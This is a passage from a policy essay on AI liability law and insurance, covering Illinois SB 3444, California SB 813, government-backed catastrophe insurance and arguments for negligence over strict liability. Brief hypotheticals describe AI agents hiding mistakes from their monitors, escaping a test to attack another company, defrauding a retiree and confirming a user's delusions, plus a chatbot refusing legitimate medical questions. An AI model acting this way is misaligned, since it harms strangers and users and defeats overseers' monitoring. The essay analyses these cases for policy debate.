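| Expected cost with the safeguard, excluding its price | $5 million | $100 million |
| Saving from the safeguard | $5 million | $100 million |

Only the insured developer would buy the safeguard, and only if the insurer notices it and lowers the premium. Like Weil, Trout expects premiums to restrain developers that don't believe in the risk. He adds that the most successful developers are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the risk, since they hold back least.

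Trout thinks that raising the cap much above about $200 billion would hardly make developers more careful and would mainly reduce how much AI they develop and deploy. By Shavell's reasoning, that reduction could be an advantage, because society is better off without a system whose expected harm, even after precautions, exceeds its benefits. Trout answers that frontier AI may also benefit people who never pay for it, which justifies keeping premiums affordable.

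### When insurance reduces risk

Insurance can also make companies more careless, since someone else pays for their mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this moral hazard. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, but says it didn't fund the research.

He first asks what would distort a company's decisions without insurance. He finds that insurers can help most when an accident harms people who aren't the developer's customers, since they can't punish it by switching to a competitor, and when the losses are catastrophic, since people tend to underestimate rare disasters. He thinks several of these distortions are present in frontier AI, including a race for market share and overconfident founders.

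Whether insurers reduce the risk depends on who they are and how they compete. An insurer that charges too little and asks few questions can take customers from a stricter one. Insurers may also have little reason to pay for safety research, because their competitors would benefit too. They have sometimes advised companies on how to avoid liability by complying superficially or hiding information. Trout therefore recommends a narrow legal mandate to carry insurance, designed to encourage a few major AI developers to share one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual. This insurer would cover the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He would prohibit developers from meeting the requirement through a "pure captive", an insurer that a company sets up to cover only itself, because it would bring in little outside money or scrutiny.

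That plan relies on a near-monopoly. A single insurer could keep the benefits of its safety research and enforce its standards, but it could also overcharge developers or keep new competitors out of the industry. A mutual run by the largest developers seems especially likely to keep competitors out. Trout's earlier paper suggests regulating premiums, which would require a regulator to judge the same uncertain risks.

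### The state as insurer of last resort

No group of insurers could cover the largest risks, so Trout proposes a government-run "AI Disaster Insurance Program". Developers who train models using more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would take over their liability for disasters that private insurers can't cover.

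US nuclear law also used to charge operators fees for federal indemnity. Each fee was the plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed rate, so an operator couldn't lower it by training staff better or replacing old pumps. Trout wants AI developers' fees to reflect risk, based on surveys of independent experts, government agencies, insurers and the developers.

The surveys would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people more for answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the group predicted. For example, if the group predicted that 15% of experts would say a model of a certain size has more than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, and 30% said so, those 30% would earn a bonus. People tend to take their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so in theory each expects to earn most by answering honestly. Trout would ignore a developer's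 own estimates when setting its fee, because the developer would want them to be low.

The method rewards experts for answering honestly, but their answers can still be wrong, and Trout accepts that it needs more testing. He also wants the fee to depend on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Two developers that train equally large models might then pay the same, even if one has much better security. This would repeat the fault he finds in the nuclear fees, unless the survey also compares the developers' safety measures. He may intend it to, since he mentions individual fees.

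The fees would help fund safety research, and the government would add money to projects that several developers support. The usual formula for this kind of matching sets a project's total funding by adding the square roots of the contributions and squaring the sum. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing.

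For human extinction, the program would work as a tax, because no government would be left to compensate anyone. For the extinction risk in Weil's $800 billion example, the fee would be $80 billion. Weil's formula works only if the developer can pay the award after a near miss. Trout's fee would be due before training, so a developer that couldn't pay it couldn't start. But the fee requires the government to estimate the risk before anything has gone wrong.

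*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) objects to state-backed compensation on other grounds, warning that the public could end up bearing AI's losses while companies keep the profits, and that countries might compete to offer the weakest rules. Trout answers that governments can't credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or an important industry, so taxpayers already carry much of the risk without receiving a fee. This is a good reason to charge developers, but a fee that was too low would give them a cheap guarantee and make the problem worse.

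### How far a model resembles a reactor

Reactors don't move, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission knows where each one is. An operator that lets its insurance lapse breaches its licence. The United States has no comparable licence for training AI models. Congress could require insurance above a threshold of computing power, but the threshold would go out of date, like Aguirre's.

The nuclear industry can also spread a loss across many reactors. If five AI developers had to provide the second layer of $15.8 billion, each would owe about $3.2 billion, compared with $165.9 million per reactor. For a $200 billion layer, each would owe $40 billion. A single flaw in a model might also damage thousands of businesses at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

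A cap on liability is riskier for AI than for nuclear power, because liability has to provide more of the incentive to be careful. An owner whose reactor melts down loses an asset worth billions. An AI developer whose agent shuts down a power grid could lose customers and its reputation, but it still has the model, and might correct the fault and sell it again.

The nuclear analogy is weakest for models that anyone can copy and change. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate, and argue that AI companies should likewise remain responsible for misuse of their systems. This makes sense for a model stolen from a badly protected server, but a developer that publishes its weights can't guard every copy, and no insurer can inspect thousands of modified versions on private computers. Exclusive liability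 would make the original developer pay for accidents involving any of these versions, while the people who modified the model would owe nothing. Insurers might refuse to cover open-weight models at all, in which case compulsory insurance would stop large developers from publishing them.

A Congressional Internet Caucus panel in Washington on 13 October 2026 discussed compulsory AI insurance modelled on Price-Anderson. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that experts there expected the insurance to be difficult to price, because AI changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same vulnerabilities. They also said that liability may be harder to establish when several parties have modified an open-source model.

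Other proposals borrow parts of the nuclear system. *Government Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* suggests a government-backed scheme for AI in areas such as healthcare and transport, where accidents would usually be smaller. Trout and colleagues think the largest risks may need a mutual insurer for frontier developers, government backing and catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds receive interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that the bonds could cover extreme AI risks that ordinary insurance can't and push AI companies to adopt stricter safety standards.

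### What insurers cover in 2026

Most insurance cover for AI in 2026 is unintended. Trout and colleagues find that insurers carry most of the risk from AI agents through "silent coverage", meaning older cyber, professional and general liability policies that don't mention AI. If a company's agent deletes a client's files, the company's professional liability policy might pay because it doesn't exclude AI. The insurer has charged nothing for that risk and may not know about it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

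Some insurers have excluded AI from their policies. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes specialist insurers and start-ups moving in to fill the gaps. An exclusion can be harmless when other cover exists. Every US property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents, but the Price-Anderson Act provides cover instead. No such scheme protects a business that loses its AI cover, or the people its AI agents might harm.

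Part of the difficulty is that insurers prefer risks that have random losses and a known maximum loss, and that they can cover at a premium customers will accept. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) includes random losses and an acceptable premium among its six criteria, and also requires a bounded maximum loss. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a 2025 analysis by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, which found that generative AI failed three of nine such criteria and was under strain on five more.

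Past claims are also a poor guide to future ones. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate it would grow about 500-fold in three years, so the oldest claims in a three-year record would involve much less capable agents. They recommend that insurers test the agents directly, much as cyber insurers use simulated attacks to test a company's defences. They think policies worth billions of dollars could be available by 2030 if insurers share data on incidents and agree on standards. Many of them work for companies that would sell this insurance, so they have a commercial interest in its success, but they acknowledge that agents have so far become harder to insure.

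They warn that a sudden withdrawal of cover could do more damage than the accident that prompted it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which grounded aircraft and froze construction projects. In their worst case, an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers reacted the same way. The federal terrorism insurance program already asks insurers to estimate the total losses from imaginary disasters, such as a bomb in a shipping container. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes a similar exercise for AI, which would give insurers some idea of their possible losses before a real disaster happens.

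## Compliance as a defence: Illinois SB 3444 and similar measures

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would have reduced AI developers' liability, whereas most of the designs described so far would increase it. A frontier developer that had published a safety plan and a short report would not have been liable for a disaster its model caused, unless the developer had acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026 but disowned the bill's liability shield a month later.

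### Which disasters the bill covered

Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations or $100 million of computing. It shields them from liability for "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also result from the model either helping someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

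SB 3444's test for autonomous conduct resembles the one in the Rhode Island and New York bills but has the opposite effect. If an agent broke into computers and destroyed $1 billion of strangers' property, those bills could make a careful developer pay because the same conduct by a person would be a crime. Under SB 3444, that fact would release the developer from liability.

SB 3444 can also protect developers from ordinary liability once an accident causes 100 casualties, while leaving them liable for smaller accidents. If an agent switches off the ventilation in a road tunnel and seriously injures 99 people, they can sue the developer for negligence. If it injures 100, a developer that has published its documents and wasn't reckless owes them nothing. A developer would therefore have little reason to buy a safeguard that limits a $1.2 billion accident to $900 million, because it could then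 be sued for negligence. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act imposes strict liability from 100 deaths.

SB 3444 protects only developers from liability. In the ARCH Act's chemical plant example, an agent releases a gas that kills 120 people. If a person would have committed a crime by releasing it, the two frontier developers would owe nothing under SB 3444. The victims could still sue the plant's owner and the software firm that built the agent, but they would have to prove negligence, and both companies might be unable to pay.

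### How a weak safety plan could qualify

SB 3444 makes publication a condition of the liability shield rather than a legal duty, so a developer could publish nothing and face ordinary liability. To qualify for the shield, a developer must publish a safety plan, follow the plan until it releases the model, and publish a report at release that summarises its test results and what it did about any risks.

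The plan has to include a "high-level summary" of several topics, but the bill sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer could write something like this:

| What the plan must describe | What a weak plan might contain |
|---|---|
| Tests for foreseeable critical harm | Staff ask the model 20 questions about attacking industrial equipment |
| Threshold for a critical risk | 20 correct answers |
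| Possible responses if a model reaches it | The company may consider delaying the release |
| Safeguards, and how the company assesses them | A filter blocks obvious requests, and staff review it once a year |
| Whether and how outsiders will assess the risk | The company doesn't plan to use outsiders |
| Monitoring after release | Staff read customers' complaints |

It would add a few lines on cybersecurity and on when a model needs new tests. Suppose the model then answers 19 questions correctly. The developer releases the model and truthfully reports that it stayed below the threshold. A few months later, the agent running on the model releases the gas.

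A jury in a negligence case could decide that 20 questions were far too few. Under SB 3444, the victims would have to show recklessness, which usually means that the developer knew about a serious risk and went ahead anyway. An email in which an engineer called the test worthless might be enough to show this, but sincere overconfidence probably wouldn't count as recklessness. A court might reject such a minimal plan, but it would have to apply a minimum standard that the bill doesn't contain.

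A more ambitious plan could leave a developer worse off. If a developer promised 500 tests and an outside review but released its model before the review was finished, it would have broken its plan and could lose the liability shield. The bill therefore gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible.

A developer doesn't need a new plan or report for a model if it doesn't reasonably foresee that the model will differ materially in capabilities or risks from one it has already evaluated. A developer with a broadly similar plan also counts as compliant if it agrees to follow the safety requirements that the EU adopted under Article 56 of its AI Act, or if it gives a US federal agency access to its models for testing, whether or not the agency approves them.

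This last provision has a drafting problem. It deems the developer to have complied with the whole subsection, including the condition that the developer didn't cause the harm recklessly. Under a literal reading, a reckless developer could keep its protection from liability by signing a testing agreement. A court would probably apply the provision only to the publishing requirements, but the legislature should have written that limit into the text.

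### OpenAI's change of position and the bill's fate

Fortune (2026) reported that experts thought SB 3444 was unlikely to pass because it was so weak on liability for catastrophes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*.

In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help coordinate state and national safety rules, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the shield for support. This explanation is hard to accept because the shield is the bill's main provision, and the publishing requirements are only conditions for getting it. The sponsor had also described the bill as "an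 initiative of OpenAI".

The state Senate extended the deadline for SB 3444 several times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 without a floor vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed another bill, SB 315, which lawmakers passed. SB 315 would require annual outside audits from 2028, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. It contains no private right of action, so victims would have to sue under other law.

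### Complete defence, evidence of care or no effect

Compliance is a nearly complete defence under SB 3444, since only intention or recklessness defeats it. Rhode Island's H 8052 provides a similarly strong defence for systems that meet the standard of care that applies to humans.

Under ordinary US negligence law, as the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* summarises it, compliance with a safety statute is evidence of care, but a jury can still find the defendant negligent. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog may be negligent. Under strict liability rules such as the ARCH Act, compliance does not affect whether the defendant must pay.

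Suppose a developer has published its plan and followed it. Its agent has a 1% chance of causing a $2 billion accident, an expected harm of $20 million. Extra monitoring that the plan doesn't mention would cost $5 million and halve that chance. For the table, suppose also that the developer can pay $2 billion, that skipping the monitoring isn't reckless, and that a jury weighing the evidence would find the developer careless in half of cases if it skipped the monitoring and in none if it didn't.

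| Effect of compliance | Expected damages without monitoring | Expected damages with monitoring | Saving from the monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Evidence of care | $10 million | nothing | $10 million |
| No effect, under strict liability | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |

The developer buys the monitoring unless compliance is a complete defence, though under the evidence rule this depends on how much weight juries give to compliance. If juries found the developer careless in only a fifth of the cases, the monitoring would save the developer $4 million, which is less than it costs.

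### The RISE Act and California's SB 813

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would protect a developer when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses its AI to serve a client. The developer would have to publish technical documentation and tell professionals about the system's known limits and failures. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or deliberately misled people. Congress hadn't passed any federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA.

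If a diagnostic model missed a tumour, the patient could sue the doctor for failing to check the result but could not sue the developer. This makes some sense when a trained person is expected to catch the model's mistakes and is insured against missing them. SB 3444 protects developers in almost the opposite situation, when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it and nobody has meaningfully intervened.

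California's SB 813 began with a broader defence than either bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the draft of March 2025, under which the state attorney general would authorise private organisations to certify AI systems. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, certification would be a complete defence to anything except intentional misconduct. The defence would cover deployers and users as well as developers, however large the harm. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system but puts its cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family couldn't recover damages from the company or the developer.

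The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. The committee worried that certifiers would compete for business by lowering their standards. In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, which a claimant could rebut with evidence.

By the summer of 2026, SB 813 no longer included even the presumption. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a version of the bill with a state commission to set auditing standards and lists no protection from tort claims. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed later amendments that removed the commission too.

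Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency is to set up a process for recognising expert auditors by 2028, but no company has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The signed law therefore drops the early draft's protection and applies roughly the ordinary US rule to AI audits.

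| Measure | Who could benefit | Condition | Effect on a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Frontier developers | Publish a plan and report, and follow the plan until release | Complete defence unless intentional or reckless |
| RISE Act | Developers whose AI professionals use | Publish documentation and known limits | Complete defence unless reckless or deliberately misleading |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Developers, deployers and users | A private body has certified the system | Complete defence unless intentional |
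| SB 813, April 2025 amendments | Developers | A private body has certified the system | Presumption of due care |
| SB 813, as signed | Any defendant | An audit to a recognised standard | Evidence for the court to weigh |

The signed law refers to an audit having taken place, whatever the auditor found. A developer might therefore cite an audit it nearly failed, though the claimant would presumably show the court the results.

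### The case for and against a compliance defence

The best argument for a compliance defence is certainty. A developer that knows what the law requires can work out before release what it might owe, and so can its insurer. Under negligence law, the developer has to guess what a jury will think reasonable several years later, when it already knows how the accident happened.

A defence can also give companies a reason to join a scheme that the state can't or won't make compulsory. An AI company gives up time and secrets when it lets outsiders examine its models, and may want something in return. The academics and civil society experts who supported an early version of SB 813 argued that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a traditional agency, and that the bill would encourage companies to meet them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee answered that companies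 might already want certification because it would win the trust of customers and government buyers. That incentive seems weaker for the risks in this debate, since customers may not care much about the danger an agent poses to strangers.

Industry groups opposed the early version of SB 813 despite its liability shield. TechNet objected that the certifying bodies might leave out industry's views. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear, and a shield gives developers little certainty if they can't tell what compliance involves.

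The main argument against a compliance defence is that it removes the reason to do more than the rules require. Suppose a regulator writes a testing standard, and a developer's engineers later discover that its agent sometimes hides mistakes from the software that monitors it. The standard doesn't cover this fault because the regulator didn't know about it. Fixing it would cost money and delay the release, while compliance already protects the developer from liability if the agent hurts someone.

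An exception for recklessness helps here, since the engineers now know about the fault. But it also gives the developer a reason not to look for faults. The California committee made a similar point about deployers, who would be better off under the early version of SB 813 if they never examined the dangers of a certified system. Not looking offers less protection under ordinary negligence law, because a jury can find that a careful company would have looked.

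The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent claimants, argued that a company that meets a demanding standard doesn't need a defence, because it can show a court that it was careful and will usually win. They also argued that it would be unfair to let a company use compliance with a poor standard against the people it injured. This is persuasive, although they give less weight to the cost of going to court to find out whether the standard was good.

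A compliance defence is easiest to justify when a regulator sets a demanding standard and keeps it up to date. SB 3444 instead lets each developer write its own standard and protects the developer from negligence claims if it complies. Aguirre's later safe harbour at least requires a regulator's approval and leaves developers liable for negligence.

### How federal law could remove state liability rules

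Congress could protect developers without making compliance a defence, by preempting state law. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can expressly bar states from making rules on a subject. Most US tort law is state law, so a broad enough federal statute could override a state's strict liability and negligence rules. If the statute created no claim of its own, victims couldn't recover from the developer, even if the developer had published no safety plan.

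Medical devices provide a precedent. A federal statute stops states from adding their own safety requirements for them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that damages under state tort law count as such requirements. A patient whose catheter had burst therefore couldn't sue its maker for negligence or strict liability over a design that federal regulators had approved.

*A New Section 230* (Carson, 2025) compares AI preemption to the federal law that protects online platforms from most claims over what their users post, and argues that preemption would give AI companies broad immunity with few safeguards in return. That fairly describes a bill that cancels state liability and puts nothing in its place, but some federal bills would do something different. Senator Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would create a federal duty of care for AI developers and let states pass more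 protective laws, according to Barnes & Thornburg.

Attempts at broad preemption have mostly failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). It would preserve generally applicable law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), so ordinary negligence claims should survive.

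Strict liability statutes written for AI are less secure against federal preemption, because they aren't generally applicable. A state could argue that a duty to pay for harm is unrelated to transparency, audits or incident reports. A developer might reply, citing *Riegel*, that the threat of damages forces it to test and disclose more than federal law requires. The state has the better argument under the wording that Broadband Breakfast quotes, but one sentence in the bill could settle the question.

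On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would leave state laws in force if they are more protective than the federal one. A strict liability statute would probably qualify, since it gives victims more than federal safety rules alone, but that depends on how "more protective" is defined. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

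Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November elections, which makes broad preemption less likely from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Crowell & Moring consider the scope and timing of new laws uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

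Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that it would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and resolves ambiguities in the states' favour. The blogger thezvi quotes his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and objects that the draft's federal standard is too weak to justify overriding any state law.

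Common law, the law that judges develop through their decisions, includes negligence and the rule on abnormally dangerous activities. On Cimino's account, a court could therefore still hold an AI developer strictly liable under that rule. But the ARCH Act and the Rhode Island and New York bills are proposed statutes, and his statement doesn't settle whether they would survive. A state that wanted strict liability for AI would need the federal bill to protect liability statutes as well.

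## Rival designs that require fault or a defect

Some legal scholars would keep AI developers liable only for carelessness or defective products, even if compliance with regulation were no defence. Ramakrishnan argues in detail for negligence. He points out that most proposals for stricter rules came before foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. People use these models for so many things that a developer can't foresee most of the ways they might hurt someone, whereas a company that makes self-driving cars can. Ramakrishnan mainly asks which rule most benefits society, and largely sets aside what a developer owes an injured stranger as a matter of fairness.

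### Benefits that developers can't charge for

A strictly liable developer pays for all the harm it causes but receives only part of the benefit it creates. Shavell's argument that strict liability produces the right level of activity works only if those shares are equal. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a chatbot that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask have a good reason, but a few will use the answer to harm themselves.

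Suppose an average answer to such a question is worth $10 to the person who gets it, earns the developer 10 cents and causes $1 of expected harm. Society gains $9 from each answer, but a strictly liable developer loses 90 cents on each one, so it trains the model to refuse. Under negligence, a developer whose model answers sensibly owes no damages, so it can let the model answer.

Weil's remedy is to pay developers for the benefits they give other people. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how the model responds. A developer given $5 million a year would keep all of it if the model refused these questions, but only $4.1 million if it answered them. The government would instead have to pay specifically for answers to this kind of question and thousands of other kinds, and he doubts it could.

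This argument is strong for medical questions, although helpful answers probably earn the developer more than the 10 cents I assumed, because customers leave a chatbot that refuses too often. The argument is much weaker when an agent robs a stranger, because an agent that doesn't steal is just as useful to honest customers.

Ramakrishnan also thinks liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market. But Congress responded to that problem by creating a fund that compensates people without proof of fault. The vaccine case therefore supports limiting what manufacturers pay, but not requiring victims to prove carelessness.

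### When a stranger misuses the model

Ramakrishnan thinks that if a chatbot taught programming so well that a beginner learned to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, virtually every court would refuse to hold the developer liable merely for releasing it. The possible misuses of a general model are also very hard to foresee, and therefore to insure against. For similar reasons, courts have declined to hold the maker of a sound component strictly liable when another company builds it into a defective product.

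A legislature could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could tell which capabilities qualify, and he expects dangerous capabilities to become common. Once many models can carry out serious cyberattacks, publishing another one might help defenders more than attackers. A strictly liable developer would still pay for the extra attacks, with no reduction for those it helped to stop. He accepts that nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

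These objections apply to Aguirre's rule and the ARCH Act, neither of which releases a developer from liability when a user deliberately causes harm. They barely apply to the Rhode Island and New York bills, which do release the developer in that case. A legislature could impose strict liability for what an agent does on its own and leave misuse to negligence law.

Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to excuse developers from all responsibility for misuse, and would let a court consider, for example, whether a developer had failed to install readily available monitoring.

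### What reasonable care might require

Ramakrishnan's account of how companies build and release models suggests what a court might look at, though it doesn't set a standard of care for each stage of a model's development.

| Stage | A possible precaution | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model to refuse dangerous requests | Instruct it to please users so strongly that it confirms a psychotic user's delusions |
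| Testing | Measure how often it behaves badly, as well as what it can do | Release it without checking whether it encourages suicide |
| Choosing how to release it | Let operators of critical infrastructure fix their weaknesses before the public gets a model that can hack | Publish the weights although strangers can easily remove the safeguards |
| Running it after release | Look for suspicious use and cut off abusers | Ignore signs that a customer is planning an attack |
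| Storing and sharing it | Protect the weights from thieves and dishonest staff | Give a copy to an outside tester without checking who works there |
| Using it inside the company | Watch for deception | Let an agent escape from a test and attack another company |

These precautions affect one another. If a company's software is good at spotting suspicious use, for example, the company needs fewer human reviewers. One advantage of negligence, according to Ramakrishnan, is that a jury can judge the developer's conduct as a whole. But the developer can't know in advance how much care is enough. California's standard instruction tells jurors to decide how "a reasonably careful person would have acted", which doesn't help a developer much in choosing between 500 safety tests and 5,000.

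### When the developer can't pay

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt the developer, even though strict liability is supposed to help most with disasters. A bankrupt developer loses the same amount however much harm it has done. Extra care therefore helps it under strict liability only by making the disaster less likely, while under negligence that care might also free it from paying if the disaster happens.

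He gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model has a 2% chance of doing $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose between three safety programmes. The table shows what each would cost the developer, including its expected damages.

| | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | $10 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| Chance of disaster | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
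| Expected harm to others | $2 billion | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Developer's total cost under strict liability | $60 million | $75 million | $205 million |
| Under negligence, if the advanced programme counts as reasonable care | $60 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| Under negligence, if only the comprehensive one does | $60 million | $75 million | $200 million |

A strictly liable developer chooses the basic programme. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced programme if a jury would accept that as reasonable care. This result supports Ramakrishnan's case for negligence. But if juries insist on the comprehensive programme, which is best for society, the developer returns to the basic one and risks bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programmes, but on his figures the comprehensive one costs twice the $100 million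 that a developer with no programme would expect to lose.

Compulsory insurance, which Weil and Trout both recommend, would change the result. If the developer had to buy $200 billion of cover at a price equal to the expected loss, the comprehensive programme would be the cheapest choice under strict liability, at a total cost of $400 million. Insurers don't yet sell policies anywhere near that size, so Ramakrishnan's argument is good for now, at least where the precautions are fairly cheap.

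He also worries that strict liability would reward developers for making harm hard to trace. If a developer runs a model on its own servers, its records may show who used the model in a cyberattack. If it publishes the weights, the victims may never find out which model the attacker used. Negligence law creates the same incentive, but under it a court might decide that publishing the weights was itself careless.

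Any kind of tort liability can also discourage companies from looking for risks, since the results might help a claimant. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks AI urgently needs regulators who can make sure developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt.

### Making fault easier to prove

Ramakrishnan accepts that current negligence law would leave some victims without a remedy. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that tricks a retired teacher into paying $8,000 for a worthless investment. Her loss is purely financial, so the developer probably had no legal duty to protect her from it. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. The Rhode Island and New York bills use much the same test, but under his rule the teacher would also have to show that the developer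 was careless.

To make carelessness easier to prove, Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioural malfunction doctrine". If an agent plainly misbehaves, a jury could infer that its developer was careless without any other evidence, much as it can when a surgeon leaves a swab inside a patient. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan is also open to strict product liability for egregious malfunctions, because they nearly always suggest carelessness.

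That brings him quite close to the supporters of strict liability. Under the stronger version of his doctrine, the teacher's claim would fail only if the developer could prove it had taken reasonable care. The two sides still disagree about who should bear the loss in that case. Ramakrishnan's concern for wider benefits is a reason to leave the loss with her, but that seems hard on someone who never chose to use the agent.

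The teacher would also have to show that more care, such as a test the developer skipped, would have prevented the fraud. Weil thinks this will be difficult because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan answers that courts relax the requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a court can infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan also suspects, though he calls this speculative, that judges might be less generous about causation under strict liability because they would have no evidence of wrongdoing.

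His criticism of treating an AI model as if it were an employee also applies to Rhode Island's bill, H 8052. A model might tell someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer carelessly gave it a faulty reference database. If the model relied on the database as sensibly as a person would, the developer might have an absolute defence under the bill, despite its carelessness. The comparison with people may also become circular. If nearly all doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness, its error rate will match theirs, however bad it is.

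### Paying twice to insure the same injury

Strict enterprise liability would make businesses pay for all the injuries their AI products cause. Geistfeld argues that this could leave potential victims worse off even if it makes AI safer. Businesses would buy liability insurance and pass the cost on in their prices. But many of their customers already have health insurance that covers the same injuries, so they would be paying for two policies.

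Suppose a home-help agent causes an average of $20 a year in medical bills per customer. Every customer has health insurance, which costs $1.20 for each dollar it pays out. Under negligence, nobody recovers anything from the developer because fault is too hard to prove. Strict liability makes the developer more careful, and average bills fall to $15. The developer's liability insurance costs $2 for each dollar of damages because the rest goes to lawyers and administration.

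| Yearly amounts per customer | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Medical bills | $20 | $15 |
| Health insurance for those bills | $24 | $18 |
| Liability insurance, paid through the price | nothing | $30 |
| Average damages received | nothing | $15 |
| Net cost to the customer | $24 | $33 |

The customer ends up $9 worse off even though the agent injures fewer people. On these figures, strict liability would have to cut injuries by almost half for customers to gain. Making the developer reimburse the health insurer wouldn't help, because the customer's premium would fall by the same $15 she would lose in damages.

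The result depends heavily on my assumptions about administrative costs. It also leaves out losses that health insurance doesn't cover, such as pain and lost earnings, for which liability insurance may be the only cover a victim has.

The argument works less well for strangers. Suppose the agent can also injure a neighbour who never bought one, and her expected medical bills are the same as a customer's. Under strict liability, her health insurance costs $18 and she receives $15 in damages on average, so her net cost falls from $24 to $3. The developer's customers pay for those damages through the agent's price. Geistfeld could answer that she probably buys other AI services, whose prices would include the cost of injuries to other people. That is fair when nearly everyone uses AI and the injuries are routine.

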